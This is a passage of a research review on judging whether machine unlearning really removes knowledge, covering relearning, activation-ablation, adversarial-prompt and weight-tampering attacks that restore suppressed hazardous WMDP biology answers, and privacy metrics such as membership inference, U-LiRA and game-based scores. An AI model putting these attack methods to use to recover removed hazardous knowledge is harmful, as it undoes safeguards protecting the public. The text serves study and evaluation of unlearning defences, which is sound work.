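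UDS is less exposed to the objection than a probe is, because it trains nothing on the forget set and subtracts what the retain model's states can do. But the layers that turn the hidden state into "Tolvik" belong to the original model and have learned about Solberg, so a faint cue may be enough for them to complete the answer. The unlearned model's own later layers might not produce the answer from the same cue. A low UDS shows that the forget set has left a trace that a retain model wouldn't have, but there may be no prompt that gets the unlearned model to state the fact.

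When the goal is to remove the influence of someone's data, that mark matters even if the model never uses it. For hazardous knowledge, what matters is how much work it would take to recover answers from the mark, compared with teaching the same material to a model that never learned it, and UDS doesn't measure this.

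## When does an attack reveal knowledge, and when does it teach it?

An attack changes an unlearned model's weights, activations or prompt to make it answer forget-set questions correctly again. If it does, researchers usually infer that unlearning didn't remove the knowledge. Suppose an unlearned model names Tolvik as Mira Solberg's birthplace after further training on football articles. The articles don't mention her or the town, so the model must have retained the fact through unlearning.

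This inference holds only if a model that never had the knowledge would not improve as much under the same attack. Such a model might improve because the attack's training data or prompt contains the answers or makes them easier to guess, or because the attack makes the model better at answering questions of any kind.

### Recovery from a few unrelated examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tried to rule out the first explanation by using very little data with almost no connection to the forgotten material. They attacked versions of Zephyr-7B, a chat model, and measured accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4 percent. One version had undergone RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text, and a second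 had undergone negative preference optimization (NPO). A third, for comparison, had received only safety training, which taught it to refuse.

| Version | Before any attack | After training on 10 retain-set examples | After training on 5 forget-set examples | After removing a direction from the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 62.4% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 47.4% | 45.1% |
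| Safety training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 57.3% | 50.7% |

Ten examples of ordinary biology can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions about hazardous biology. At least for RMU, the model was also largely intact before the attack, so the attack didn't just repair a broken model. Its accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 57.1 percent, against 58.1 percent for the original model. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three versions recovered fully. The ten-example attack recovered less, but it is better evidence of hidden knowledge because ten examples can teach a model much less.

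The attack in the last column involves no training. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and unlearned models on forget-set topics and removed the main difference while the model was running. The original model knows the answers, so using it in the calculation may leak them. When they used only the unlearned model to estimate the direction to remove, the RMU version still reached 52.5 to 54.6 percent. They also raised its score to 54.0 percent by deleting 0.9 percent of its weights, which is unlikely to have taught it biology.

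Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, likewise found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the performance that two unlearning methods had removed. But "unrelated" can mean several things. The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) grades its relearning data by relevance to the forget set and excludes any information needed to answer the test questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that similar sentence structure matters more than one might expect. Training on text structured like the forgotten text restored almost all the lost performance after about 24 steps, while text structured like the test questions restored much less. This suggests that relearning can undo a block on certain kinds of sentence without supplying the facts. But such training also teaches stock phrasing, so the recovery should be compared with the effect of the same training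 on a model that never knew the facts.

### Can questions about one author help with another?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many such recoveries are weaker evidence of retained knowledge than they seem. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, ten for each author, and trained the language model Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 had no prior knowledge of these fictitious authors, but its accuracy on held-out questions still rose significantly. Since there was no knowledge to recover, the training must have taught the model something that helped with the held-out questions.

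Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in TOFU. GPT-4 invented all the authors, and a model could learn, for example, that their names tend to match their birthplaces. If a question about Mira Solberg offers Tolvik, Kyoto, Lagos and Lima, the model could guess Tolvik from the name alone. The model may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions, or learned that the correct options have a recognisable style.

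A simpler explanation is that some of the held-out questions were about authors who also appeared in training. Feng and colleagues treat the questions as being about different people, but there are ten for each author, and they don't say that they kept each author's questions together when splitting the data. If they chose 500 of the 2,000 questions at random for training, about 93 percent of the remaining questions would concern an author who also appeared in training. With 100 training questions, the figure would be about 37 percent. Learning that Solberg writes Norwegian sea stories makes it easier to guess where she was born, even if facts about different authors are uncorrelated.

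In either case, a rise in accuracy after training on part of TOFU isn't enough to show that an unlearned model had hidden knowledge. The relearning score of Dorna and colleagues already allows for this by comparing the unlearned model's gain with the retain model's. The result is less of a threat to the WMDP experiment, in which ten examples raised accuracy by about 32 percentage points. The smallest training set in the TOFU experiment was ten times as large, and its questions may have shared authors with the test. (In discussing that WMDP experiment, Feng and colleagues say that five retain-set examples raised accuracy to 62.4 percent, but that figure comes from five forget-set examples.)

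### How much information fits in a prompt?

A prompt leaves the weights unchanged but could still teach a model something, because a long prompt can contain a lot of information. Łucki and colleagues ran an automated search for a string of at least 100 tokens that would help the unlearned model when placed before any WMDP question. The string they found looks like nonsense to a human, but it raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9 to 53.9 percent.

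Feng and colleagues ask whether the string could simply contain the answers. The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so 100 tokens can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

They round the accuracy up to 55 percent and the number of questions to 1,300. Specifying one of four options takes two bits, so they estimate the information in the correct answers as

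$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

The prompt has just enough room, and they conclude that nobody can tell whether it revived old knowledge or supplied new knowledge.

The second estimate is too high, because a model gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the four options are equally likely, the least information per question that allows an accuracy of $p$ is

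$$R(p) = \log_2 4 - H(p) - (1-p)\log_2 3,$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. This gives 0 bits at 25 percent accuracy and 2 bits at 100 percent. At 55 percent it gives about 0.29 bits, or some 380 bits for 1,300 questions. The prompt therefore has about four times the capacity it would need, which seems to make the objection stronger.

A prompt doesn't necessarily contain all the information it could, though. The search used only six WMDP questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. It also favored prompts that brought the unlearned model's activations closer to those of the original model, which can answer many of the other questions. But it compared activations only on the six questions, and the answers to more than a thousand others could not plausibly have entered the prompt through them.

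A prompt fitted to six questions could still teach a model a useful habit. If the correct options in WMDP tend to be longer than the wrong ones, a string that makes the model prefer long options will raise its score on every part of the test. Counting bits can't rule this out, since a rule such as "choose the longest option" takes very few bits. Running the same search on a model that lacks the knowledge would show how much of the gain comes from such habits.

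Feng and colleagues tried to show directly that a prompt can inject knowledge. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted to the answers, then used seven of the questions to search for a prompt on that copy. They report that the prompt raised accuracy on the whole test from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. Their wording is a little ambiguous about which model received the prompt, but it was almost certainly the ordinary one. They attribute both figures to "the same base model", and the overfitted copy should have scored far above 39.9 percent without the prompt.

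The ordinary model had never gone through unlearning, so a large gain from a prompt doesn't by itself show that unlearning failed. Nor does it show that the prompt contained the answers. The ordinary model already knew enough biology to score 39.9 percent, and the prompt may have helped it use that knowledge. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a prompt-based attack raised an ordinary Llama-3-8B model's accuracy on the same test from 70 to 75 percent without an overfitted copy. The missing comparison is a prompt found with the same seven questions on the ordinary model. If that prompt worked as well, the overfitted copy's knowledge of the answers wouldn't be needed to explain the gain.

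Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators state and limit how much information an attack can add. They also favour the adversarial compression ratio, which divides the length of an answer by the length of the shortest prompt found that makes the model produce it. A prompt much shorter than the answer is unlikely to have supplied it. On a sample of WMDP's biology questions, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. These ratios compare token counts, which can understate how much of the answer the prompt supplied. A prompt can use any token in the vocabulary, whereas the words of an English answer are fairly predictable, so a prompt slightly shorter than the answer could still contain all of its information.

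### When recovery depends on the answer format

With the optimised prompt, the RMU model scored 53.9 percent when Feng and colleagues took the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as its answer, but only 26.3 percent when it had to write the answer itself. With training, accuracy by letter returned to about the original level, but accuracy measured by the probability of each option's text did not, especially after NPO. Recovery took fewer training examples when their format matched the data used for unlearning.

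Feng and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the knowledge is really in the model. But a model that picks the right letter more often than an ignorant model would must have information about the answer from somewhere, even if it can't write the answer down. It may fail to write the answer because unlearning has damaged its ability to write. Łucki and colleagues found that their best prompts recovered most of the hazardous knowledge on multiple-choice questions without necessarily making the model able to hold a conversation. Doing better than an ignorant model in one format is therefore evidence of stored information, even if the model fails in another, because failure in one format is weak evidence of removal.

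The difference matters more for judging misuse. Someone who wants help with a dangerous procedure needs more than the letter of a multiple-choice answer, so a developer who wants to suppress useful output should test written answers. The ranking of methods can also change. When Feng and colleagues ran short searches for a prompt that would make a model write the correct answer, they succeeded less often with the RMU model than with the original, but more often with the NPO model.

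### The same attack on a model that never knew

The most direct control is to run the same attack on a retain model. *UNO* (2025), a paper on unlearning for image generators, used images from a forgotten class to briefly train both unlearned models and a model retrained without that class, then compared how often they generated it. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one, which suggests leftover knowledge. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less. Each figure comes from a single attack and 128 generated images, so small differences mean little, but the opposite results on the two datasets show why an unlearned model's gain should be compared with a retrained model's.

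WMDP has no retain model, but an evaluator can at least check whether the attack has improved the model in general. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a version of Zephyr-7B that gradient ascent had ruined. Relearning raised its accuracy on the forget set by about 17 percentage points, but it also raised its accuracy on general questions from 26 to 55 percent. The attack had partly repaired the whole model, so much of the gain on the forget set may reflect a restored ability to answer questions rather than recovered knowledge.

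The size of a gain is also hard to interpret when models start from different scores. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods at points where their accuracy on the forget set is nearly equal before the attack, then measures accuracy after it.

### Facts that don't give each other away

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test around facts that are independent of each other. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. If a model unlearns both facts and then recovers the second after training on the first, that training can't have taught it the second.

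Their definition of removal makes the same point in terms of information. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the original model, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, and $Y$ the answer to a question that nobody could guess. Unlearning has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the king had taken the throne in 1978 and the training data had said so, the weights after unlearning would show no predictable difference.

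Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Make the model unlearn all the facts.
2. Divide the facts at random into a training part, $T$, and a test part, $V$.
3. Train the unlearned model on $T$.
4. Measure its accuracy on $V$.

The attacker can use much more data than in an ordinary relearning test, because training on $T$ should never reveal $V$. In most experiments, $T$ contained 628 facts and $V$ 157. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the final test used multiple-choice questions, so a method had to remove facts and not just one way of stating them.

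The facts came from four sources. The first was a list of twentieth-century events and their years. The second was MMLU, a general-knowledge test, divided into subject areas with little in common. The third was WMDP. Deeb and Roger cut its biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785 because the original contained near-duplicates, such as two versions of a question about a program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and training on one would have taught the model the answer to the other. For the fourth, they invented names and birth years at random and taught them to the model by fine-tuning.

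They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and calculated

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

For the three sets of real facts, the rate was at least 88 percent with every method, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 percent. For the invented birthdays, the rate was again high after RMU, but it was below 35 percent after gradient difference (gradient ascent with retain-set training) and after training on random wrong answers.

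The formula doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scores 70 percent and the unlearned model 61.6 percent, the recovery rate is 88 percent. Subtracting the 25 percent expected by chance from both scores lowers it to 81 percent. The correction matters more for low rates. A model that only guesses would have a recovery rate of 25 percent even if the original answered every question correctly, so a rate below 35 percent may mean that the attack recovered almost no knowledge.

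Deeb and Roger checked whether the birthdays were independent by taking a model that had never seen any of them and training it on $T$. Its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2 percent. Guessing on 157 four-choice questions gives 25 percent on average, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the best of several attempts could easily reach 31.2 percent by luck. The prompt experiments lack this control. With it, the high recovery after RMU on the birthdays is particularly good evidence that the method hides facts without removing them.

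No such control exists for the real facts, because no comparable model has been trained without twentieth-century history. Some of the recovery could come from rough knowledge that the attack makes easier to use. For example, a model that knows something about Spain might narrow down the year of the king's accession. But rough knowledge is unlikely to explain why models unlearned with three different methods returned to nearly their original accuracy on three sets of facts.

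They also tested whether the attack would find knowledge known to be in the model. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, until the model got 98 percent right. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, using other people's birthdays as the retain set so that the model had to hide particular birthdays rather than the whole subject. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35 percent, and the attack brought it back to 83 percent. The attack has therefore passed tests on both facts known to be present and facts known to be absent.

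Small flaws in the data can change the result. An early version of the birthday set accidentally listed a few names twice, with different birth years, and the attack recovered the forgotten birthdays whichever of the three unlearning methods was used. After a reviewer's question, Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods. They don't explain why a few duplicates mattered so much. The duplicates didn't simply give away the answers, because the two entries for each name had different birth years.

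The contrast between real and invented facts also affects how far TOFU results apply elsewhere. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned by fine-tuning are more superficial and easier to remove than facts learned during the original training. If they are right, methods may look better on TOFU than they would on a deployed model's knowledge of biology. The evidence is limited to one invented dataset, which also differed from the others because it was random and meaningless.

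A failed attack doesn't prove removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on $T$ might not reach the parts that hold $V$. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) applied its method to facts on five topics, then trained the model on two of those topics. This brought back only 3 of 60 answers on the other three topics after 200 steps, and 9 of 60 after 1,000 steps. The method may have removed most of the knowledge, or the attack may not have reached it. It is also unclear how many of the nine answers a model that never knew the facts would have got right after the same training.

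The design doesn't work for skills. Training on half of a set of programming exercises improves performance on the other half, because the exercises share methods. A general ability can't be divided into independent facts, so developers need a different test of whether they have removed such an ability.

### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

A model that resists every known attack can still fail against a new one. Che and colleagues asked whether changing a model's weights or activations, which they call tampering, could help predict how it would respond to untried prompts. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions of the model during each, and added one published model, for a total of 65. They ran six tampering attacks and five prompt-based attacks on every model, using the prompt-based ones as stand-ins for unknown attacks.

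The table shows WMDP biology accuracy for the version from each method that best combined low hazardous knowledge with good general performance.

| Method | How it works | Before any attack | Best prompt-based attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | Reverses training on the forget set only | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
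| RMU | Scrambles activations on hazardous text | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| RMU with adversarial training | Does the same while an opponent disturbs the activations | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| RepNoise | Makes activations on hazardous text resemble noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate ignorance of the topic | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | Moves activations away from their original direction | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
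| TAR | Trains the model to withstand further training | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PB&J | Removes parts of the activations that matter for the forget set | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Tampering raised the accuracy of the model trained with representation rerouting from 0.26 to 0.66, although an evaluator limited to prompts would conclude that the method had worked almost perfectly. Only TAR resisted tampering, and its model could barely produce fluent text.

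Some of the tampering attacks trained on forget-set papers, so they could have taught the model as well as revealed what it already knew. An attack that trained only on harmless biology papers gives better evidence of hidden knowledge. After a single training step, accuracy rose by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

Che and colleagues found that the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private prompt-based attack, whose details most of the team didn't know, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning can thus serve as a cautious estimate of what a new prompt might recover, but the five exceptions mean that it isn't an upper limit. If fine-tuning also teaches the model something, this does little harm to the estimate, because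 the error makes it more cautious. But in a test of whether unlearning removed the knowledge, the same error would count against a method that had succeeded.

Che and colleagues also found that the 11 attacks had much in common. Three underlying factors explained 89 percent of the variation in the attacks' success between models. When they used four attacks to predict the worst result from a prompt-based attack, including tampering among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. Including tampering didn't help predict the average result.

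The gain is modest, partly because the prompt-based attacks were so similar. Their success rates correlated with each other at between 0.78 and 0.97, so one attack already predicts another well. A new attack that worked differently would be a harder test. Tampering might then add more, or both kinds of prediction might fail. The 65 models are also closely related, since they all come from one original model and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs.

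Predictions were weaker when the questions changed. Che and colleagues also gave the models a separate test of hazardous biology from the UK AI Security Institute, and scores on it had a correlation of 0.64 with WMDP accuracy. After accounting for that correlation, they found that the results of most tampering attacks on WMDP were little help in predicting a model's score on the other test. Evaluators who want to know how a model would answer different questions therefore need to test it on those questions directly.

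## How are privacy metrics of unlearning validated?

A person who asks a company to delete their data may worry less that a model will repeat the data than that someone could tell the model was trained on it. In Lee and colleagues' example of a medical diagnosis model, anyone who can tell that a patient's record was in the training data can link the patient to the disease, even if the model never repeats any of the record. Membership inference measures this kind of leak.

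### Why the lowest score is not the target

The simplest attack classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on it is low, meaning that the model assigns it a high probability. An evaluator measures how well the attack separates the forget set from a holdout set of similar examples that the model never trained on.

Unlearning usually raises the loss on the forget set. If the loss rises too little, the forget set still looks like training data, but too large a rise also reveals the removal, because the model then assigns a patient's ordinary record a far lower probability than other ordinary records. Counting only how many forget-set examples the attack labels as training data would give this over-unlearning a perfect score of zero, so the target has to be the retain model's score.

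MUSE's privacy metric, PrivLeak, measures the distance from that target:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unl}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{ret}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ret}}}.$$

The two AUCs measure how well an attack called Min-K% Prob separates the forget set from the holdout set, one using the unlearned model and the other using the retain model. The attack uses only the tokens in a text to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Lee and colleagues specify that over-unlearning gives a positive PrivLeak and under-unlearning a negative one. These signs require the AUC to be the probability that a forget-set example scores as less familiar to the model than a holdout example. Computing the AUC in the more usual direction reverses the signs.

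Suppose the retain model's AUC is 0.48.

| Model | AUC | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.12 | −75% |
| Unlearned too little | 0.36 | −25% |
| Retain model | 0.48 | 0% |
| Unlearned too much | 0.96 | +100% |

Dividing by the retain model's AUC corrects for differences between the forget set and the holdout set that are unrelated to training. Such differences do occur. *GROM* (2026), a paper on unlearning without iterative training, reports PrivLeak values above 100 percent for two older methods on MUSE's news articles. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, this is possible only if the retain model's AUC was below 0.5.

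When Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods, only one avoided severe leakage. Small differences in PrivLeak are harder to interpret. *GROM* reports −3.80 percent for its own method on the news articles, which would be a change of 0.018 in the AUC in the example above. *EvoMU* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, warns that Min-K% Prob can vary widely between random samples of the data. Dorna and colleagues also found that quantization and relearning easily disturb membership metrics.

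PrivLeak can also be zero when unlearning has failed completely. If half the forget set ends up with a much lower loss than the holdout set and the other half with a much higher one, the two halves average out to an AUC of 0.5. This looks ideal, but an attacker could identify every example in the forget set.

### One rule for all examples, or one for each

In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) measured how much the usual tests miss. Most researchers had used population attacks, which apply the same rule to every example, rather than per-example attacks, which derive a separate rule for each one.

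Suppose models recognise a clear photograph of a dog with 97 percent confidence if they never trained on it, and with 98 percent if they trained on it and then unlearned it. For a blurry photograph, the figures are 30 and 60 percent. An attacker who applies a single threshold of 80 percent will label the clear photograph as training data and the blurry one as new, whatever the model trained on. But an attacker who knows the typical figures for the blurry photograph can infer from a confidence of 58 percent that the model probably trained on it.

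Hayes and colleagues adapted a per-example attack known as LiRA, for likelihood ratio attack, and called their version U-LiRA. It estimates two distributions of a model's confidence in an example, one for models that unlearned the example and one for models that never trained on it. Let $o$ be the confidence of the model under test, on a scale that makes the distributions roughly normal, and let $\mathcal{N}_u$ and $\mathcal{N}_r$ be the normal curves fitted to the unlearned and the retrained models. The predicted probability that the example was in the training data is

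$$p_{\text{member}} = \frac{\mathcal{N}_u(o)}{\mathcal{N}_u(o) + \mathcal{N}_r(o)}.$$

If unlearning is perfect, the two curves coincide and the probability is always 1/2.

Estimating the curves takes many models. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images, and made each one separately unlearn 40 different forget sets of 200 images. This produced 10,240 unlearned models for each unlearning method, half for comparison and half as targets. For each image, the attack used 128 comparison models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

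Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best population attack were both right more than 78 percent of the time. After unlearning with the two strongest methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. U-LiRA's accuracy exceeded 50 percent by two to three times as much. The population attack did worse despite having an advantage, since it learned its rule from outputs of the model it was attacking.

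The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the attack that needs less compute may be enough for a developer who only wants to choose between methods. But that attack's low accuracy isn't evidence that people's data is safe.

Averages also hid harm to individuals. Under every method, some forget-set images became easier to identify after unlearning. Unlearning could also reduce privacy for people who had not asked for deletion. After NegGrad+, nearly 70 percent of the retain-set images in the class being tested became easier to identify, probably because the method continues to train on the retain set.

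A smaller experiment with the language model PaLM 2 shows over-unlearning develop during training. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 of their own: random strings, invented private information and false statements. They then tried to remove one of these three groups. When they removed the random strings by further training on the other data, U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply after two passes, then returned to its level before unlearning by the tenth. By then, the model was assigning the strings a suspiciously low probability, rather than the suspiciously high one it had assigned before unlearning. For the private information and the false statements, accuracy never fell below 80 percent.

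These figures may be somewhat too high. The comparison models that had not seen the forget set had trained on none of the 300 special examples, while the unlearned models had trained on all three groups and unlearned only one. U-LiRA could therefore have detected the effects of the other two groups. The curves were also much less certain than in the image experiment because there were only ten comparison models of each kind.

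U-LiRA can also miss leaks. For one image, the unlearned models' confidence values did not follow the normal curve that U-LiRA assumes, and the attack was right only 50.1 percent of the time. A method that assumed no particular distribution was right 55.6 percent of the time. An attack's success is therefore a lower limit on how much a model leaks.

An attack can also miss failures by checking the wrong outputs. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, studied classifiers that had to forget a whole class. Most methods lower the probability of the forgotten class without accounting for the others. But a retain model trained without cats gives higher probabilities to similar classes, such as dogs, when it is shown a cat. His attack checks the probabilities of these neighbouring classes and exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, because those tests were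 designed for random forget sets, where no class disappears.

### How the NeurIPS competition measured forgetting

In a 2023 NeurIPS competition, 1,121 teams tried to make a model forget some of its training data. The model estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces, and the forget set contained the photographs of people who had asked for deletion. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers scored the entries.

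Training and unlearning both involve randomness, so each produces a distribution of possible models. The organisers call a method $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{retrained} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{unlearned} \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are close to zero, no test can reliably distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones.

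Nobody can check every set $R$, so the organisers estimated $\varepsilon$ from the errors of the best attack they could find. Let $a$ be the share of unlearned models that the attack mistakes for retrained ones, and $b$ the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones. Then

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{ \log\frac{1-\delta-a}{b},\; \log\frac{1-\delta-b}{a} \right\}.$$

If $a$ is 0.1, $b$ is 0.2 and $\delta$ is negligible, the two logarithms are 1.50 and 2.08, so the estimate is 2.08. An attack that guesses at random, with both error rates at 0.5, gives an estimate of 0.

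The organisers estimated $\varepsilon$ separately for each photograph in the forget set, because two methods with the same overall $\varepsilon$ can treat individual photographs very differently. For each photograph, they tried many rules and kept the one that best distinguished unlearned models from retrained ones. Some rules used two thresholds, because some methods produced confidence values bunched in the middle of the retrained models' range, where a single threshold can't separate them. Each increase of 0.5 in a photograph's $\varepsilon$ halved the points awarded for it. They averaged the points and multiplied the result by the model's accuracy relative to a retrained one, on the retain set and on test data. The entry with the best forgetting score, which had removed 99 percent of the model's weights, lost the most from this adjustment.

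Triantafillou and colleagues later compared this procedure with versions that need more computation. The table shows how many models each version trains from scratch for 20 repeated estimates, each based on 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models.

| Version | Original models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| New models for every estimate | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| One collection of models, reused for every estimate | 1,024 | 1,024 |
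| A single original model, one collection of retrained models | 1 | 1,024 |

Reusing one collection of models and resampling repeatedly from a limited pool both gave scores similar to those of the full version and the same ranking of methods. The exception was the version with a single original model, which the competition had used with 512 retrained models. It underestimated one leading entry, which adds no random noise of its own, because that method's results from one original model are too alike to cover the range of retrained models.

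Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that training more than a thousand models to check one unlearned model would defeat the purpose of unlearning. Such a check makes sense only if researchers can evaluate a method once and then rely on it for other forget sets and datasets, which requires evidence that its performance carries over. When Triantafillou and colleagues applied the methods to a dataset of handwritten characters with little further tuning, only some of the leading entries still beat older methods.

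A popular alternative that takes little compute is to compare the accuracy of the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set. It did poorly, as several methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores. This happens because two models can make the same number of mistakes and still differ in their confidence on every photograph.

### A game that retraining always wins

An imperfect attack can give a retrained model a worse score than a model produced by an approximate unlearning method, even though the retrained model never saw the forget set. In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) used the idea of a game from cryptography to design a metric that rules this out.

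In the game, a challenger representing the unlearning method randomly divides a dataset into a retain set, a forget set $F$ and a test set $T$, with $F$ and $T$ the same size. The challenger trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. An adversary receives the unlearned model and some examples, all from $F$ or all from $T$, and has to guess which set they came from.

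If $S$ is the collection of all possible divisions of the data, the adversary's advantage is

$$\text{Adv} = \left|\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \Big( \Pr[\text{guess } F \mid \text{examples from } F_s] - \Pr[\text{guess } F \mid \text{examples from } T_s] \Big)\right|.$$

The quality of the unlearning method is 1 minus the advantage of the best possible adversary. Computing this exactly would mean going through every division in $S$, so Tu and colleagues use only two. They play the game once, swap the forget and test sets, and play it again.

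Suppose an attack guesses "forget set" whenever it sees a cat, and that by chance cats make up 60 percent of $F$ but 40 percent of $T$. Against a retrained model, its difference in the first round is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The exchange doesn't change the retrained model, which trains only on the retain set, but cats now make up 40 percent of the forget set and 60 percent of the test set. The difference is therefore $-0.2$, and the average over the two rounds is zero. The bias cancels in the same way for any attack. If an unlearned model leaks enough to add 0.3 in both rounds, the differences are 0.5 and 0.1, and their average is 0.3, the amount added by the leak.

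Two independent random divisions would not work, because some examples could be in the forget set both times. An attack that always guessed "forget set" for those examples would gain an advantage even against a retrained model. Tu and colleagues also argue against subtracting the retrained model's score, which is close to what PrivLeak does, because it can lead to absurd results.

Validating the metric required models with controllable leakage. These were trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any single example can affect the model. A parameter, also written $\varepsilon$, sets the limit, and a higher value allows more leakage. As $\varepsilon$ rose from 50 to 600 and then to no limit, the measured quality of unlearning fell, as it should, while retrained models scored close to 1 throughout.

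This confirms the trend but not the theory behind it. Tu and colleagues prove that the advantage is at most

$$2\left(1 - \frac{2 - 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}\right).$$

An advantage can't exceed 1, so for small $\delta$ the formula limits it further only when $\varepsilon$ is below $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The lowest $\varepsilon$ in the experiment was 50, so the formula placed no useful limit on the advantage there.

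Two older metrics did worse in the same experiment. On a scale where higher means better unlearning, the interclass confusion test of Goel and colleagues gave the approximate method SSD 0.976 and retraining 0.962 at $\varepsilon = 50$. A score based on the ordinary AUC ranked a model that had unlearned nothing above all six approximate methods when training had no privacy limit. The second result may not be entirely due to a flaw in the metric. If the methods over-unlearned, their forget sets could have become easier to identify. The confusion test was built to detect swapped labels, so there is little reason to expect its scores to follow a privacy limit closely.

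The new metric depends on the strength of its attacks. A model that had unlearned nothing scored 0.587, so in practice the scale runs from about 0.6 to 1, and a score of 0.8 is only halfway. Tu and colleagues say that better attacks would improve the metric. They used four, none of which derives a separate rule for each example as U-LiRA does. The metric uses the best result from these attacks, so adding a stronger one can only make the test stricter.

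### Testing without a retrained model

The game can score an unlearned model without a retrained one, but it needs a second original model, trained after the two sets are swapped. An auditor who has only the finished model can't train one. In *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a test that requires no further training.

Their idea is that training on a group of examples leaves the model's responses to them statistically linked, because all of them helped shape the same parameters. The test divides the group into two random halves and records the model's internal activations for each. It then computes the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a general measure of dependence:

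$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{Tr}(KHLH).$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples in each half, $K$ and $L$ are tables of the similarities between activations within each half, and $H$ is a matrix that subtracts averages. The test shuffles one half 200 times to get a distribution of values. It does the same for a group of examples known to be in the training data and a group known not to be. Unlearning counts as successful if the forget set's distribution is closer to that of the unseen examples than to that of the training examples.

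Zhang, Li and colleagues validated the test on retrained models because they knew exactly which images those models had been trained on. They drew groups of images from the retain set and the forget set and checked whether the test classified each group correctly. They scored the test by F1, which combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of cases found, and is 1 for a perfect test. The table shows the results when the forget set was 5 percent of the training data.

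| Dataset and network | 400 images | 1,000 images | 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
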